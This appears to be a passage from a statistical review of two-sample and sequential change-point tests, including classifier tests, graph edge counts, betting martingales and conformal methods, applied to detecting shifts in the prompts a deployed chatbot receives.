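where Φ is the cumulative probability of a standard normal variable and z is 1.645 for the 5% level. With 1,000 test prompts, an accuracy of 51% gives a power of 0.16, 53% gives 0.60 and 55% gives 0.94. A classifier that is nearly useless for identifying the source of any one prompt can therefore make a powerful test.

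The coin-toss argument fails when prompts are not independent. A random split puts near-copies from one user in both the training and test sets, so the classifier can beat chance just by recognising them.

Lopez-Paz and Oquab checked the false-alarm rate by drawing pairs of samples from the same one-dimensional normal distribution, with 25 to 10,000 points per sample. Every test they tried kept to the 5% level, allowing for random variation. But they ran only 100 repetitions at each size, and with so few, a test with a true rate of 5% can easily produce a measured rate anywhere from 1% to 9%. The check therefore rules out only large errors in the false-alarm rate. It also used independent numbers instead of text.

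They also applied the test to 5,903 papers from Neural Information Processing Systems (NIPS), a machine-learning conference. A small neural network was trained to distinguish papers on Bayesian inference, neuroscience, deep learning and statistical learning theory. At a nominal level of 1%, the test detected the difference in all 500 trials for each of five pairs of categories, using test sets of 138 to 394 papers. When both samples came from Bayesian inference, it falsely detected a difference in 0.2% of trials. A standard MMD test detected the same five differences in 88% to 100% of trials, but its false-alarm rate was 2.2%, more than twice the nominal level. The network's features were also interpretable, and those most active for learning theory corresponded to word stems such as "inequ", "tight" and "hilbert".

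These results show that a classifier test can work on real text, but the task was much easier than monitoring. The two samples of papers had no categories in common, as if new users had replaced all the old ones. The experiment doesn't show whether the test would detect a new source that supplied 5% of prompts.

A classifier can also detect a difference that is real but unimportant. Lopez-Paz and Oquab compared photographs with computer-generated images and found that every test separated them almost perfectly, even when the generated images looked good, because those images contained a faint checkerboard pattern. The tests could rank the image generators only when they used features from a network trained on natural photographs instead of raw pixels. Similarly, a classifier could separate old prompts from new ones just because the logging software changed how it records line breaks.

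### Training data, test data and random forests

Power increases with both the classifier's accuracy and the size of the test set, but prompts used for testing can't be used for training. With 2,000 prompts split in half, an accuracy of 53% gives a power of 0.60. If the operator trains on 1,600 and tests on 400, the extra training must raise the accuracy to 54.7% to keep the same power. Simple classifiers need less training data but miss complicated differences, so the best split depends on the classifier and on the change, which the operator has not yet seen.

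Hediger, Michel and Näf (2019), in *On the Use of Random Forest for Two-Sample Testing*, avoid splitting the prompts into training and test sets by using a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of several hundred decision trees. The procedure trains each tree on its own random sample of the prompts, drawn with replacement, which leaves out about a third of them. The trees that were not trained on a prompt then classify it. This uses every prompt for both training and testing, and the resulting error rate is called the out-of-bag error.

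The binomial distribution no longer applies, because each prompt helps to train the trees that classify the others. Hediger and colleagues instead shuffle the labels, usually 100 times, and grow a new forest after each shuffle. They also record the highest feature importance in each of these forests. A feature counts as significant if its importance in the forest trained on the true labels exceeds 95% of these maxima. In one example with five features, the distributions differed only in a correlation of 0.8 between the last two, and the method identified exactly those two. When they spread a weaker correlation over all five features, the test still detected the difference, but no feature was significant.

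Their simulations show how much the out-of-bag error can help. In one of them, the points form a grid of clusters, and only the correlations within the clusters change. With 300 points per sample and a 5% level, the power over 500 runs was:

| Dimensions | Clusters | MMD | Forest with half held out | Forest with out-of-bag error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 9 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
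| 3 | 8 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 27 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.08 |

The out-of-bag test had the most power in every row, although it too had almost none left with 27 clusters.

In 200 dimensions, the results depended on the type of change. When the mean shifted in only two coordinates, both forest tests beat the MMD tests by a wide margin, as Friedman's advice about decision trees would suggest. But the out-of-bag forest also did very well when the shift was spread evenly over all 200 coordinates, where only an MMD test with a tuned kernel matched it. Combining hundreds of trees can evidently overcome much of the weakness of splitting on one coordinate at a time. When each coordinate kept its distribution and only the correlations among 60 coordinates changed, the ordinary MMD test had far more power than the forests.

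Hediger and colleagues also simulated contamination, in which a new source supplies part of the second sample. The new source differed from the old one only in 20 of 200 coordinates, where its values were whole numbers with the same mean and variance as before. No test had any power until the contamination fraction exceeded 50%. Even when the new source supplied the entire sample, the out-of-bag forest detected it only about 40% of the time, and the kernel tests stayed near 5%. The change was deliberately subtle, so forests may still detect small fractions of a more obvious source.

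### Windows of unequal size

Accuracy is a poor test statistic when one window is much larger than the other. With 10,000 reference prompts and 1,000 current ones, a classifier that labels every prompt "reference" is right 91% of the time. If one kind of request becomes five times as common, two thirds of the pooled examples of that kind still come from the reference window, so "reference" remains the most accurate label for them. A classifier trained for accuracy may therefore miss the change completely.

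Hediger and colleagues proved that this problem does not disappear with more data. If the windows differ in size, some changes are undetectable from the predictions of even the most accurate possible classifier, one that knows both distributions exactly. In their solution, the classifier labels an input "current" when its estimated probability of being current exceeds the current window's share of the training data, here 1/11, instead of 1/2. The test then averages the two windows' error rates with equal weight. If P = Q, the expected value of this average is 1/2 for any classifier.

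With this lower cut-off, the smallest possible average error is (1 − TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same set of prompts. TV is zero only when P = Q, so a classifier can do better than chance whenever P and Q differ.

### Whether accuracy wastes power

Training a classifier means learning where two distributions differ, which seems harder than deciding whether they differ at all. In *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing*, Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman (2016) asked how much power a test loses by training a classifier first. They studied linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which draws a flat boundary between two sample means, on normal data with a known covariance shared by both samples.

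Let Ψ be the distance between the two centres, in standard deviations. With n points per sample in d dimensions and a small Ψ, the best possible worst-case power is about

Φ( nΨ²/√(8d) − z ).

The formula for the LDA test has the same form with a smaller constant, so for a fixed Ψ both tests need a sample that grows in proportion to √d. In Ramdas and colleagues' formula, the constant is smaller by a factor of 2.5. But their derivation uses a variance of 1/(2n) for the test error, and an average over n test points has a variance of at most 1/(4n). With the smaller variance, the factor is √π, so the LDA test needs about 1.8 times as many prompts as the best test.

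For example, if two windows of 1,000 prompts in 384 dimensions have centres 0.3 standard deviations apart, the best possible power is 0.49. A boundary based on the true centres would classify 56% of prompts correctly, but LDA trained on 500 prompts from each window reaches only about 51.4%, which gives a power of 0.23. Ramdas and colleagues conjectured that testing each point with a classifier trained on all the others might recover the lost power. A random forest's out-of-bag error is similar, because it tests each point using only the trees that were not trained on it.

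Gerber, Han and Polyanskiy (2023), in *Minimax optimal testing by classification*, proved that two-sample tests based on yes-or-no predictions can match the best possible worst-case sample size, up to a constant factor, in every class of distributions they studied. This holds even though counting correct answers seems to discard information, because a prediction made with 51% confidence counts as much as one made with 99%. When both distributions are known, the best test instead adds up the logarithms of the density ratios, which gives stronger evidence more weight.

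A simple classifier is enough for categorical data, such as the topic of each prompt. For each category, it picks the window where that category appeared more often in the training half, breaking ties at random, and predicts that window for every item of that category in the test half.

Their result for smooth densities is less encouraging for embeddings. The required sample grows as TV^−(2 + d/(2β)), where TV is the total variation distance between the distributions, d is the dimension, and β measures how smooth the densities are. With β = 1 in two dimensions, halving the distance takes 8 times as many observations. In 384 dimensions it takes 2¹⁹⁴ times as many. No test has a better worst-case rate than a classifier test, but even that rate requires too many observations to be usable. Tests can therefore succeed on embeddings only if real changes are simpler than the worst case.

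Gerber and colleagues also found that the most accurate classifier is not always the best one for testing. Suppose a classifier flags some prompts as new, and let s be the difference between the shares it flags in the two windows. If it flags about half of all prompts, the sample needed is proportional to (1/s)(1 + 1/(4s)). If it flags almost none of the prompts in one window, the 1/(4s) term nearly vanishes, because rare flags vary less by chance and a small excess of them is stronger evidence. For s = 0.05, this reduces the required sample by a factor of about six, ignoring constant factors.

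### Fifty new prompts in a thousand, with a classifier

In the earlier example, a script sent 50 of the 1,000 current prompts, and the embedding separated them perfectly from the rest. The total variation distance is 0.05, so no classifier can exceed an accuracy of 52.5%. The best classifier labels the script's prompts "current" and everything else "reference". With half of the 2,000 prompts held out for testing, the formula gives a power of 0.47 for this classifier, compared with 0.31 for the Friedman-Rafsky test.

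A real classifier could easily do worse. For example, one that recognised the script but guessed at random on ordinary prompts would have an accuracy of 51.25% and a power of 0.20, which is lower than the power of the Friedman-Rafsky test.

The limit of 0.47, however, comes from the binomial threshold, even though the evidence of a change can be strong. The test set contains about 25 of the script's prompts. If the classifier flags only those, every flagged prompt comes from the current window, which would happen less than once in 30 million tries with random labels. The binomial threshold doesn't reflect this because it is set as if the accuracy varied as much as a series of coin tosses. Hediger and colleagues' test estimates the variance from the error rates in each window, and with this classifier it would detect the script almost every time.

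Shuffling only the test labels and leaving the classifier unchanged works equally well. Ramdas and colleagues prefer to retrain the classifier after each shuffle and expect the two procedures to differ little. Here the difference could be large, because a classifier retrained on shuffled labels may flag half of all prompts, which makes its accuracy vary much more.

Continuous scores can also help, depending on how the operator compares them. Suppose the script's prompts score close to 1, while ordinary prompts score about 0.49 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Comparing the average scores in the two windows then has a power of about 0.94. A rank test such as Mann-Whitney has a power of only 0.39, because ranks don't reflect how far the script's scores lie from the rest. The choice of one-dimensional test matters a great deal for a small and distinctive source, although Friedman expected it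 to matter little.

| Test for 50 script prompts in 1,000 | Power |
|---|---|
| Accuracy, with random guesses on ordinary prompts | 0.20 |
| Friedman-Rafsky | 0.31 |
| Ranks of scores | 0.39 |
| Accuracy of the best classifier, binomial threshold | 0.47 |
| Average score | 0.94 |
| Flags for the script only, variance estimated by window | above 0.99 |

All of these figures except the Friedman-Rafsky one assume that the classifier learned to recognise the script from the about 25 examples in the training half. That is plausible for near-identical requests but much less so for a varied new source.

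When the 50 extra prompts were ordinary programming requests, raising the share of such requests from 50% to 52.5%, the Friedman-Rafsky test had a power of 0.05. The best classifier, which labels programming requests "current" and all others "reference", has an accuracy of 51.25% and a power of 0.20. Even a classifier trained on this one feature alone would learn the reverse rule about one time in five, because programming requests would be more common in the reference half of its training data. That lowers its power to about 0.16, which is three times the power of the Friedman-Rafsky test but roughly half the 0.30 from comparing the two shares directly.

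## Theory of testing the same stream again and again

The guarantees described so far cover a single comparison, but an operator who monitors a chatbot compares windows every day. If nothing has changed, a test at the 5% level raises a false alarm on any one day with probability 0.05. Over 30 independent checks, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 0.79. For this reason, Li and colleagues warn that p-values from the Friedman-Rafsky test become invalid if an analyst keeps recomputing them as data arrive. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) notes that the original MMD test also assumes a fixed sample.

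Daily checks are not independent if they all use the same reference window. For a one-sided comparison of average scores in windows of equal size, sharing the reference lowers the probability of any false alarm in 30 checks to about 0.40. The expected number of false alarms is still 30 × 0.05 = 1.5, but they come in clusters. An unusual reference window differs from most later windows, so the test raises false alarms day after day.

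The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the nominal level by the number of checks. Each of the 30 checks then has a level of 0.17%, and the probability of any false alarm in the month is at most 5%, however the checks depend on one another. The cut-off rises from 1.645 to 2.94 standard deviations. In the example with 50 script prompts in 1,000, this reduces the power of the Friedman-Rafsky test from 0.31 to 0.04 and the power of the average classifier score from 0.94 to 0.60.

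### Run length and delay

A monitor with a fixed false-alarm probability per check will eventually raise a false alarm. The average run length is the mean number of checks up to the first false alarm when nothing has changed. The detection delay is the time from a change to the alarm. Xie describes online monitoring as a trade-off between the two, since raising the alarm threshold lengthens both.

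With independent checks, the average run length is 1 divided by the false-alarm probability per check, and the mean delay is 1 divided by the power. Suppose the script supplies 5% of prompts every day from some date on, and the operator draws two fresh windows of 1,000 for each daily check:

| False-alarm probability per check | Average run length | Delay, Friedman-Rafsky | Delay, average score |
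|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 days | 3.2 days | 1.1 days |
| 0.17% | 600 days | 27 days | 1.7 days |

The 27-day delay is so long partly because each check does not use the evidence from earlier days. A better monitor would combine evidence over time.

### Scanning a log for the time of the change

Chen and Zhang (2015), in *Graph-Based Change-Point Detection*, apply the edge count to a log without choosing the two windows in advance. They build one graph, such as a minimum spanning tree, on all N prompts. For every possible change time t, they count the edges that join the first t prompts to the rest. On a tree, the expected count is 2t(N − t)/N, which is the earlier formula with windows of t and N − t prompts. The expected count and the spread both depend on t, so Chen and Zhang standardise each count and use the largest shortfall below the expected count as the test statistic.

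Suppose the eight prompts from the earlier example arrived in the order A to H. The tree stays the same, and only the dividing line moves:

| Change after prompt | Edges across | Expected | Shortfall in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1.75 | −0.38 |
| B | 2 | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| C | 2 | 3.75 | 1.46 |
| D | 1 | 4.00 | 2.37 |
| E | 1 | 3.75 | 2.29 |
| F | 2 | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| G | 1 | 1.75 | 1.13 |

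The maximum is 2.37, which puts the change after D. To get a p-value, the operator shuffles the order of the prompts many times and repeats the whole search after each shuffle, so the p-value accounts for the number of change times tried. For large logs, Chen and Zhang give a formula that avoids shuffling.

The test has less power when it has to search for the date of the change. With 2,000 prompts and a scan over the middle 90% of the log, the maximum must reach about 3 for a test at the 5% level, compared with 1.645 when the operator knows the date. Fifty script prompts in the second half lower the count by only 1.15 standard deviations, so the scan would almost always miss them.

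*Asymptotic Distribution-Free Change-Point Detection for Multivariate and Non-Euclidean Data* (Chu and Chen, 2019) extends the scan to changes in spread, which the ordinary edge count can miss in high-dimensional data. The method separately counts the edges within the earlier prompts and within the later prompts. If the later prompts are more spread out, the earlier group has more internal edges than expected and the later group has fewer, even when the number of edges between the groups hardly changes.

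Both methods apply to a log of fixed length, so an operator who repeats the scan every day as the log grows faces the problem of repeated testing again.

### Betting on where each prompt came from

A sequential test accumulates evidence and allows a check after every prompt. One way to build such a test is to imagine a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets that the two windows differ. The game must be fair or unfavourable if they don't, so that a large gain is evidence of a change. With a classifier, each round has five steps:

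1. Take the next reference prompt and the next current prompt.
2. Use a classifier trained only on earlier pairs to give each prompt a probability of coming from each window.
3. Multiply the money by 4 × (the probability given to "reference" for the reference prompt) × (the probability given to "current" for the current prompt).
4. Fire if the money has reached 1/α, which is 20 at the 5% level.
5. Only then add the pair to the training data and update the classifier.

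Ramdas (2026), in *Log-optimal two-sample testing by betting*, shows why the expected money cannot grow under the null hypothesis. Let a be the average probability of "current" that the classifier gives to prompts from the common distribution. If the two prompts are independent, the money is multiplied on average by 4a(1 − a), which is at most 1 whatever the classifier has learned. As in the one-off classifier test, this guarantee fails if the classifier has already trained on the prompts it scores, so it must score them before training on them.

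A short run could look like this, with much clearer differences than real prompts would show:

| Pair | Probability of "reference" for the reference prompt | Probability of "current" for the current prompt | Multiplier | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 1.08 | 1.43 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 2.08 | 2.97 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.98 | 2.91 |
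| 6 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 2.52 | 7.32 |
| 7 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 2.55 | 18.67 |
| 8 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 2.24 | 41.83 |

The test raises an alarm after pair 8. If nothing had changed, a gambler who planned to stop on reaching 20 units would have at most 1 unit on average, and so would reach 20 in at most one run in 20. This bound, known as Ville's inequality, covers all the checks together, which makes the test anytime-valid. The gambler's money at any point is an e-value, meaning a non-negative quantity whose expected value under the null hypothesis is at most 1.

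In *Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting*, Shekhar and Ramdas (2021) developed a general version of the game that needs no classifier. They learn a function g, with values between −1/2 and 1/2, that tends to be higher for reference prompts than for current ones. Each bet multiplies the money by 1 + λ(g(x) − g(y)), where x is the reference prompt, y is the current prompt and λ sets the size of the bet. In their main example they estimate g from the MMD. Unlike the ordinary MMD test, theirs needs no permutations.

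Pandeva, Bakker and colleagues (2022), in *E-Valuating Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, propose a test that processes data in batches. They train a classifier on all earlier batches, then divide its likelihood on the next batch by that of the best model under the null hypothesis. Each ratio is an e-value, and they multiply the ratios across batches. With 2,000 prompts in ten batches, nine batches serve as test data, whereas an ordinary classifier test might hold out half. In their experiments, this test reached full power with less data than standard classifier tests, and its false-alarm rate stayed well below the nominal level.

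### How fast the money grows

Ramdas proved that the logarithm of the money cannot grow faster, on average, than

KL(P, M) + KL(Q, M)

per pair, where M is an equal mixture of P and Q, and KL(P, M) is the average of log(p/m) over draws from P. He also constructed a test that approaches this limit for every P and Q. A classifier falls short of the limit to the extent that its probabilities differ from the true ones.

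For the script that supplies 5% of current prompts, the ideal classifier multiplies the money by 2.05 each time a script prompt appears and loses less than 0.1% of it on each pair without one. The fifth script prompt triggers the alarm, after about 100 pairs on average. When the share of programming prompts rises from 50% to 52.5%, even the ideal classifier needs about 4,800 pairs to trigger the alarm.

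Real classifiers start untrained, so they need more data than the limit implies. For two normal distributions one standard deviation apart, the limit implies an alarm after about 13 pairs. In Ramdas's simulations, a kernel-based classifier took 38 on average, and Shekhar and Ramdas's MMD test took 53. For a shift of half a standard deviation in one dimension, the averages were 130 and 148. Adding nine coordinates that did not change raised them to 214 and 325, although the ideal classifier would have needed no more data.

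The anytime guarantee also makes these tests conservative. Ramdas ran the classifier test 1,000 times on each of four pairs of identical distributions, with up to 1,000 pairs of observations per run. The test falsely detected a difference in 5 to 13 of every 1,000 runs, while its nominal level allowed 50. An operator who will check only once should therefore prefer a fixed-sample test. Ramdas proved that, for data with finitely many categories, one betting test loses all power against differences that shrink like N^(−1/2) if it is checked only at the end. A permutation test on the same statistic keeps the power of the classical test.

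### Changes that come late

In *Sequential Covariate Shift Detection Using Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, Jang, Park and colleagues (2022) gave up the anytime guarantee, arguing that no method that limits false alarms over all time can guarantee to detect a late change. Their method also predicts each input's source before training on it, but it uses only the accuracy over a recent window and raises an alarm when a confidence interval for that accuracy excludes 1/2. The false-alarm bound holds at each check separately, so 100 checks with a 1% bound can produce one false alarm on average.

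Jang and colleagues tested their method on photographs, with 60 dog breeds as the source and 60 others as the changed inputs. When the change was sudden, the method needed 190 changed images to reach a detection rate of 80%, while a version that set aside every second image for testing needed 720. A test with a learned kernel needed 180, but its false-alarm rate was about 2% instead of the intended 1%. When the share of changed images rose gradually, their method needed 620 and the learned kernel 790, and none of the other five methods reached 80%.

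Their argument against anytime-valid tests goes too far, because a test can still detect a late change, with a longer delay, if the gambler reserves money for later. Suppose a new gambler starts each day, and the one who starts on day t receives 1/(t(t + 1)) of the original unit. These shares add up to 1, so the 5% guarantee still holds. The gambler who starts on day 100 must multiply the stake by about 200,000 instead of 20, which takes about four times as long at the same growth rate.

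The Shiryaev-Roberts procedure avoids this growing delay by controlling the average run length instead. It gives each new gambler a full unit and raises an alarm when the gamblers' combined money reaches a threshold c. If nothing has changed, the total rises by at most 1 per step on average, so the average run length is at least c.

### Conformal test martingales and WATCH

A conformal test martingale is built from bets on how strange each new observation is. The operator gives every observation a strangeness score, such as the distance to its nearest neighbour. The new observation's p-value is the share of all scores so far, including its own, that are at least as high, with ties broken at random. If the sequence is exchangeable, these p-values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

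The gambler then bets against that even spread. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the gambler's money by 1 + ε(p − 0.5) after each observation, where ε is −1, 0 or 1. With ε = −1, a p-value of 0.1 multiplies the money by 1.4, so 14 such values in a row turn 1 unit into more than 100. When the p-values are evenly spread, the average multiplier is 1, so the probability of ever reaching 100 units without a change is at most 1%.

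This test fires on any change in the data, even a harmless one. WATCH is designed to ignore changes in inputs that a prediction model can handle. It runs one martingale on the inputs alone and another on the model's prediction errors. When the input martingale detects a change, WATCH trains a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones and gives more weight to the old observations that resemble the new ones. The error martingale then fires only if the relation between inputs and correct outputs has changed, or if the inputs have changed too much for reweighting to work.

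In an experiment on medical spending, Prinster and colleagues changed the mix of inputs without harming the model, whose 90% prediction intervals still contained the true value at least 90% of the time. Averaged over 200 runs, the standard martingale crossed its alarm threshold and the weighted one did not. On photographs, WATCH did not fire for slight changes in brightness but did for severe ones. When the researchers changed the relation between inputs and outputs in three datasets, WATCH fired after 116 to 190 observations on average, compared with 537 to 803 for a method that tracks the model's error rate and has a similar guarantee.

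None of these experiments used a language model's inputs. WATCH also needs a correct answer for each input to compute the prediction errors, and operators rarely have one for every prompt. Without these answers, they can use only the input martingale, which also raises alarms on harmless changes.

### Dependent prompts and harmless drift

An anytime-valid test may be checked at any moment, but it still relies on assumptions about the data:

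| Test | What the false-alarm guarantee requires when nothing has changed |
|---|---|
| Bonferroni correction | Each separate test is valid |
| Graph-based scan | The whole log is exchangeable |
| Classifier bet with factor 4 | Given the past, the two prompts in a pair are independent and share a distribution |
| Bet on g(x) − g(y) | Given the past, swapping the two prompts in a pair does not change their joint distribution |
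| Standard conformal martingale | The whole sequence is exchangeable |
| Weighted conformal martingale | The weights are correct, and each observation may depend on which earlier ones occurred but not on their order |

Prinster and colleagues added the condition about order in a later version, after finding that their original theorem was false without it. Conversations break this condition, because a user's next message usually replies to the latest answer.

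The two bets on pairs allow the distribution to drift as long as both streams drift together. This suits a comparison of two regions' traffic on the same day, but it does not help an operator who compares today's prompts with last month's, because only the current stream can drift.

Near-copies from a single user, such as fifty variants of one request, can also cause the classifier bet to raise an alarm. After the first few, the classifier may give each new variant a probability of 0.9 of being current. If it gives the paired reference prompts 0.5, each pair multiplies the money by 1.8, and six pairs turn 1 unit into 34, which is enough for an alarm.

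An operator can avoid assuming independence within a stretch of traffic by setting the threshold from past stretches. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) does this to predict whether an AI agent's run will fail. The method records the highest score in each past successful run and sets the threshold near the top of those maxima. Keeping the false-alarm rate at or below 5% with 95% confidence requires at least 59 such runs. An operator who treated each week of traffic as one run would need at least 59 weeks without a relevant change, and those weeks would have to be independent of one another.

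Even when its assumptions hold, an anytime-valid test will fire on harmless drift, because its guarantee covers only the case where P and Q are exactly equal. Any lasting difference that the classifier can learn makes the money grow until the test fires. At a million prompts a day, the 4,800 pairs needed to detect a rise in programming prompts from 50% to 52.5% arrive in about seven minutes. Detecting a rise to 50.25% takes about half a day. Lowering α from 5% to 0.1% makes these waits only about 2.3 times as long, because they grow with log(1/α).

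## Simulated data in many dimensions

An operator usually has hundreds of coordinates and perhaps a thousand prompts, far from the conditions most of the theorems above assume. Simulations show how the tests behave in that situation. Many of the results below come from only 100 trials, so a measured power of 0.50 could easily come from a true power between 0.40 and 0.60.

Simulations cannot show whether prompts resemble the simulated data. In *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity*, a review of 118 methods, Stolte, Kappenberg and colleagues (2023) warn that conclusions from a simulation can be badly wrong for real data that don't follow the assumed distribution. Nearly all the simulations below use normal distributions or simple variations on them.

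### A wider spread that hides a shifted centre

A location change shifts the centre of a distribution, and a scale change alters its spread. Chen and Friedman showed that a scale change can prevent the edge-count test from detecting a location change. They drew 1,000 points from a standard normal distribution in 100 dimensions, and another 1,000 from a normal distribution whose centre was at distance 1 from the first. The test detected this difference in most runs. When they also made the second distribution's standard deviation 10% larger in every coordinate, the test missed the difference in most runs, even though the two distributions now differed more.

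A typical run with both changes gave these counts:

| Links in the tree | Observed | Expected with no change |
|---|---|---|
| Between the samples | 979 | 1,000 |
| Within the narrower sample | 991 | 499.5 |
| Within the wider sample | 29 | 499.5 |

The edge-count test uses only the first row, where the count of 979 is about 0.9 standard deviations below its expected value, for a p-value of about 0.17. The values in the other two rows are far from what shuffled labels would produce.

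Distances in 100 dimensions explain this result. A standard normal point almost always lies about 10 units from the centre, because its squared distance is the sum of 100 squared coordinates that average 1 each. Points from the wider distribution lie about 11 units away, so the two samples form an inner and an outer layer. Two inner points are typically 14.1 units apart, an inner and an outer point 14.9, and two outer points 15.6. The nearest neighbour of an outer point therefore tends to be an inner point. The tree in the table is close to one that first joins all the inner points and then attaches each outer point to one of them. Such a tree has 1,000 between-sample edges, exactly the number expected when nothing has changed.

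Henze and Penrose's proof of consistency still holds, but the outer layer would need enough points to bring some of them close together. Chen and Friedman estimated how many points fit on a sphere of radius 1 without any two lying closer than 1, and got about 10¹⁰ in 30 dimensions and 10²⁰ in 65. Their formula ignores the gaps between points, so its estimates are much too high. In 24 dimensions it gives about 100 million, while the true maximum is 196,560. But the true maximum also grows exponentially with dimension, so their conclusion stands.

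The cancellation is exact only when the windows are equal in size. Suppose 10,000 reference prompts form the inner layer and 1,000 more varied current prompts form the outer one. If every outer prompt attached to an inner one, the tree would have 1,000 between-sample edges instead of the expected 1,818, and the test would detect the change. If the current prompts were the less varied ones, the tree would have about 10,000 between-sample edges, and a test that rejects only when there are too few such edges would miss the change.

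Chen and Friedman found this second pattern in real phone records. They compared the daily call networks of 87 people on 236 weekdays and 94 weekend days, measuring the distance between two days by the number of caller-receiver pairs that differed. Three trees contained 508 edges between a weekday and a weekend day, well above the expected 403. They contained 330 edges between two weekdays, where 504 were expected, and 149 between two weekend days, where 80 were expected. Calling patterns apparently varied more on weekdays.

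### Counting the links within each window

Chen and Friedman's remedy is to count the links within each window separately. Let R₁ be the number of links within the reference window and R₂ the number within the current window. For a graph with |G| links, the expected counts are

μ₁ = |G| m(m − 1) / (N(N − 1)) and μ₂ = |G| n(n − 1) / (N(N − 1)).

The generalised edge-count statistic is

S = (R₁ − μ₁, R₂ − μ₂) Σ⁻¹ (R₁ − μ₁, R₂ − μ₂)ᵀ,

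where Σ is the two-by-two matrix of the variances and covariance of R₁ and R₂ under shuffling. A departure in either direction makes S larger.

Zhu and Chen (2023), in *A new robust graph for graph-based methods*, give an equivalent form that is easier to interpret:

S = Z_w² + Z_diff².

Z_w is a standardised weighted sum of R₁ and R₂ that responds mainly to location changes. For windows of equal size, its square equals that of the standardised edge count. Z_diff is the standardised difference R₁ − R₂, which responds to scale changes. With no change, Z_w and Z_diff are uncorrelated and approximately standard normal in large samples. S then approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, and a test at the 5% level signals a change when S exceeds 5.99. Chen and Friedman checked this approximation against 10,000 shuffles and found it good enough for samples in the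 hundreds, though slightly conservative.

In the typical run above, R₁ − R₂ was 962. For windows of equal size, the variance of this difference is about V/4, where V is the sum over all points of the squared gap between a point's number of links and the average number, which is two. Even if these squared gaps averaged 100 per point, 962 would be more than four standard deviations from zero.

The following table gives the number of detections in 100 trials, with 50 normal points per sample and a 5% level:

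| Change | Dimensions | Edge count, 1 tree | Edge count, 5 trees | S, 1 tree | S, 5 trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 10 | 12 | 47 | 9 | 34 |
| Location | 50 | 37 | 73 | 25 | 59 |
| Location | 100 | 57 | 90 | 34 | 82 |
| Scale | 2 | 22 | 41 | 20 | 56 |
| Scale | 5 | 12 | 24 | 37 | 64 |
| Scale | 20 | 7 | 18 | 66 | 80 |

Chen and Friedman chose a different size of change for each dimension to keep the power moderate, so results in the table are comparable within a row but not between rows. In five dimensions, the edge count already detected far fewer scale changes than S. Tests designed for normal data also did poorly on scale changes in many dimensions. A likelihood-ratio test that allows for unequal variances detected 69 of them in two dimensions but only 12 in 20 dimensions, because it must estimate many variances and covariances from 50 points.

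S has less power than the edge count when only the location changes, because it also tests for a kind of change that did not happen. It also has less power against the script that sends 50 of 1,000 current prompts, which lowers the edge count by 1.15 standard deviations and leaves R₁ − R₂ almost unchanged. By the same approximation, S would detect the script with probability 0.16, compared with 0.31 for the Friedman-Rafsky test.

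The matrix Σ also matters. Chen and Friedman tried adding the two deviations without it, as |R₁ − μ₁| + |R₂ − μ₂|. For a location change in 100 dimensions, with 100 points per sample and one tree, this sum detected 20 of 100 cases and S detected 71. In many dimensions some points have very many links, and which window such a point falls in is random. R₁ and R₂ therefore often move far in opposite directions when nothing has changed, but they seldom rise together. S uses Σ to give opposite movements less weight than a joint rise of the same size.

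### Links with a direction

Nearest-neighbour graphs offer another way to separate the two layers, because their links have a direction. Each point links to its K nearest neighbours, which need not link back. Kanekar counted only the links from the first sample to the second, and compared a one-sided test, which detects a change when there are too few of these links, with the two-sided version described earlier. The simulated samples had 12,000 and 8,000 points in 25 dimensions and differed in the variances of ten coordinates.

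When the second sample was wider, few links from the first sample reached it, and the one-sided and two-sided tests worked equally well. When the second sample was narrower, it formed the inner layer and received more links than expected. The one-sided test then had almost no power even against large changes, while the power of the two-sided test hardly changed.

Kanekar repeated the comparison with minimum spanning trees on 900 and 600 points and found little difference between the one-sided and two-sided versions. Edges in a tree have no direction, so the surplus from the outer layer and the deficit from the inner one are combined in a single count. If they cancel, testing for too many edges as well as too few does not help. For an operator who uses trees and worries about scale changes, S is a better choice than a two-sided edge count.

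Zakharov and colleagues introduced a related test, ASK-NN, which counts links from reference points to other reference points and signals a change when there are too many. Every reference point has exactly K links, so more links within the reference window mean fewer links to points outside it. ASK-NN is therefore the same as Kanekar's one-sided test except in how it sets the threshold.

Zakharov and colleagues simulated 250 normal points per sample in 2 to 2,500 dimensions. ASK-NN had the most power against scale changes at every dimension, with the MMD second. An older test that counts same-sample neighbours in both windows lost almost all its power, for the same reason as the edge count. The current sample was always the wider one, with up to ten times the reference sample's standard deviation. Kanekar's results imply that ASK-NN would do very badly if the current sample were narrower,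 which could happen if a varied group of users left and the remaining prompts were more alike. The MMD and Hotelling's T² test did best against location changes, though ASK-NN also had some power.

### Hubs

A hub is a point with far more links than most others. Hubs become common in many dimensions because a point slightly nearer the centre than average is nearer to almost every other point. In 100 dimensions, a standard normal point at distance 8.5 from the centre has an average squared distance of 172 to other points, compared with 200 for a point at distance 10.

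Zhu and Chen linked each of 200 points to its five nearest neighbours, giving an average of ten links per point, counting links in both directions. The five points with the most links averaged 17 links in 5 dimensions and 50 in 500, and the increase was already large at about 50 dimensions. They then tested for a slight scale change in 1,000 dimensions after giving five of the 200 points the wrong window label. The power of S fell dramatically when these were the five points with the most links, but only a little when they were five random points or the five farthest from the centre.

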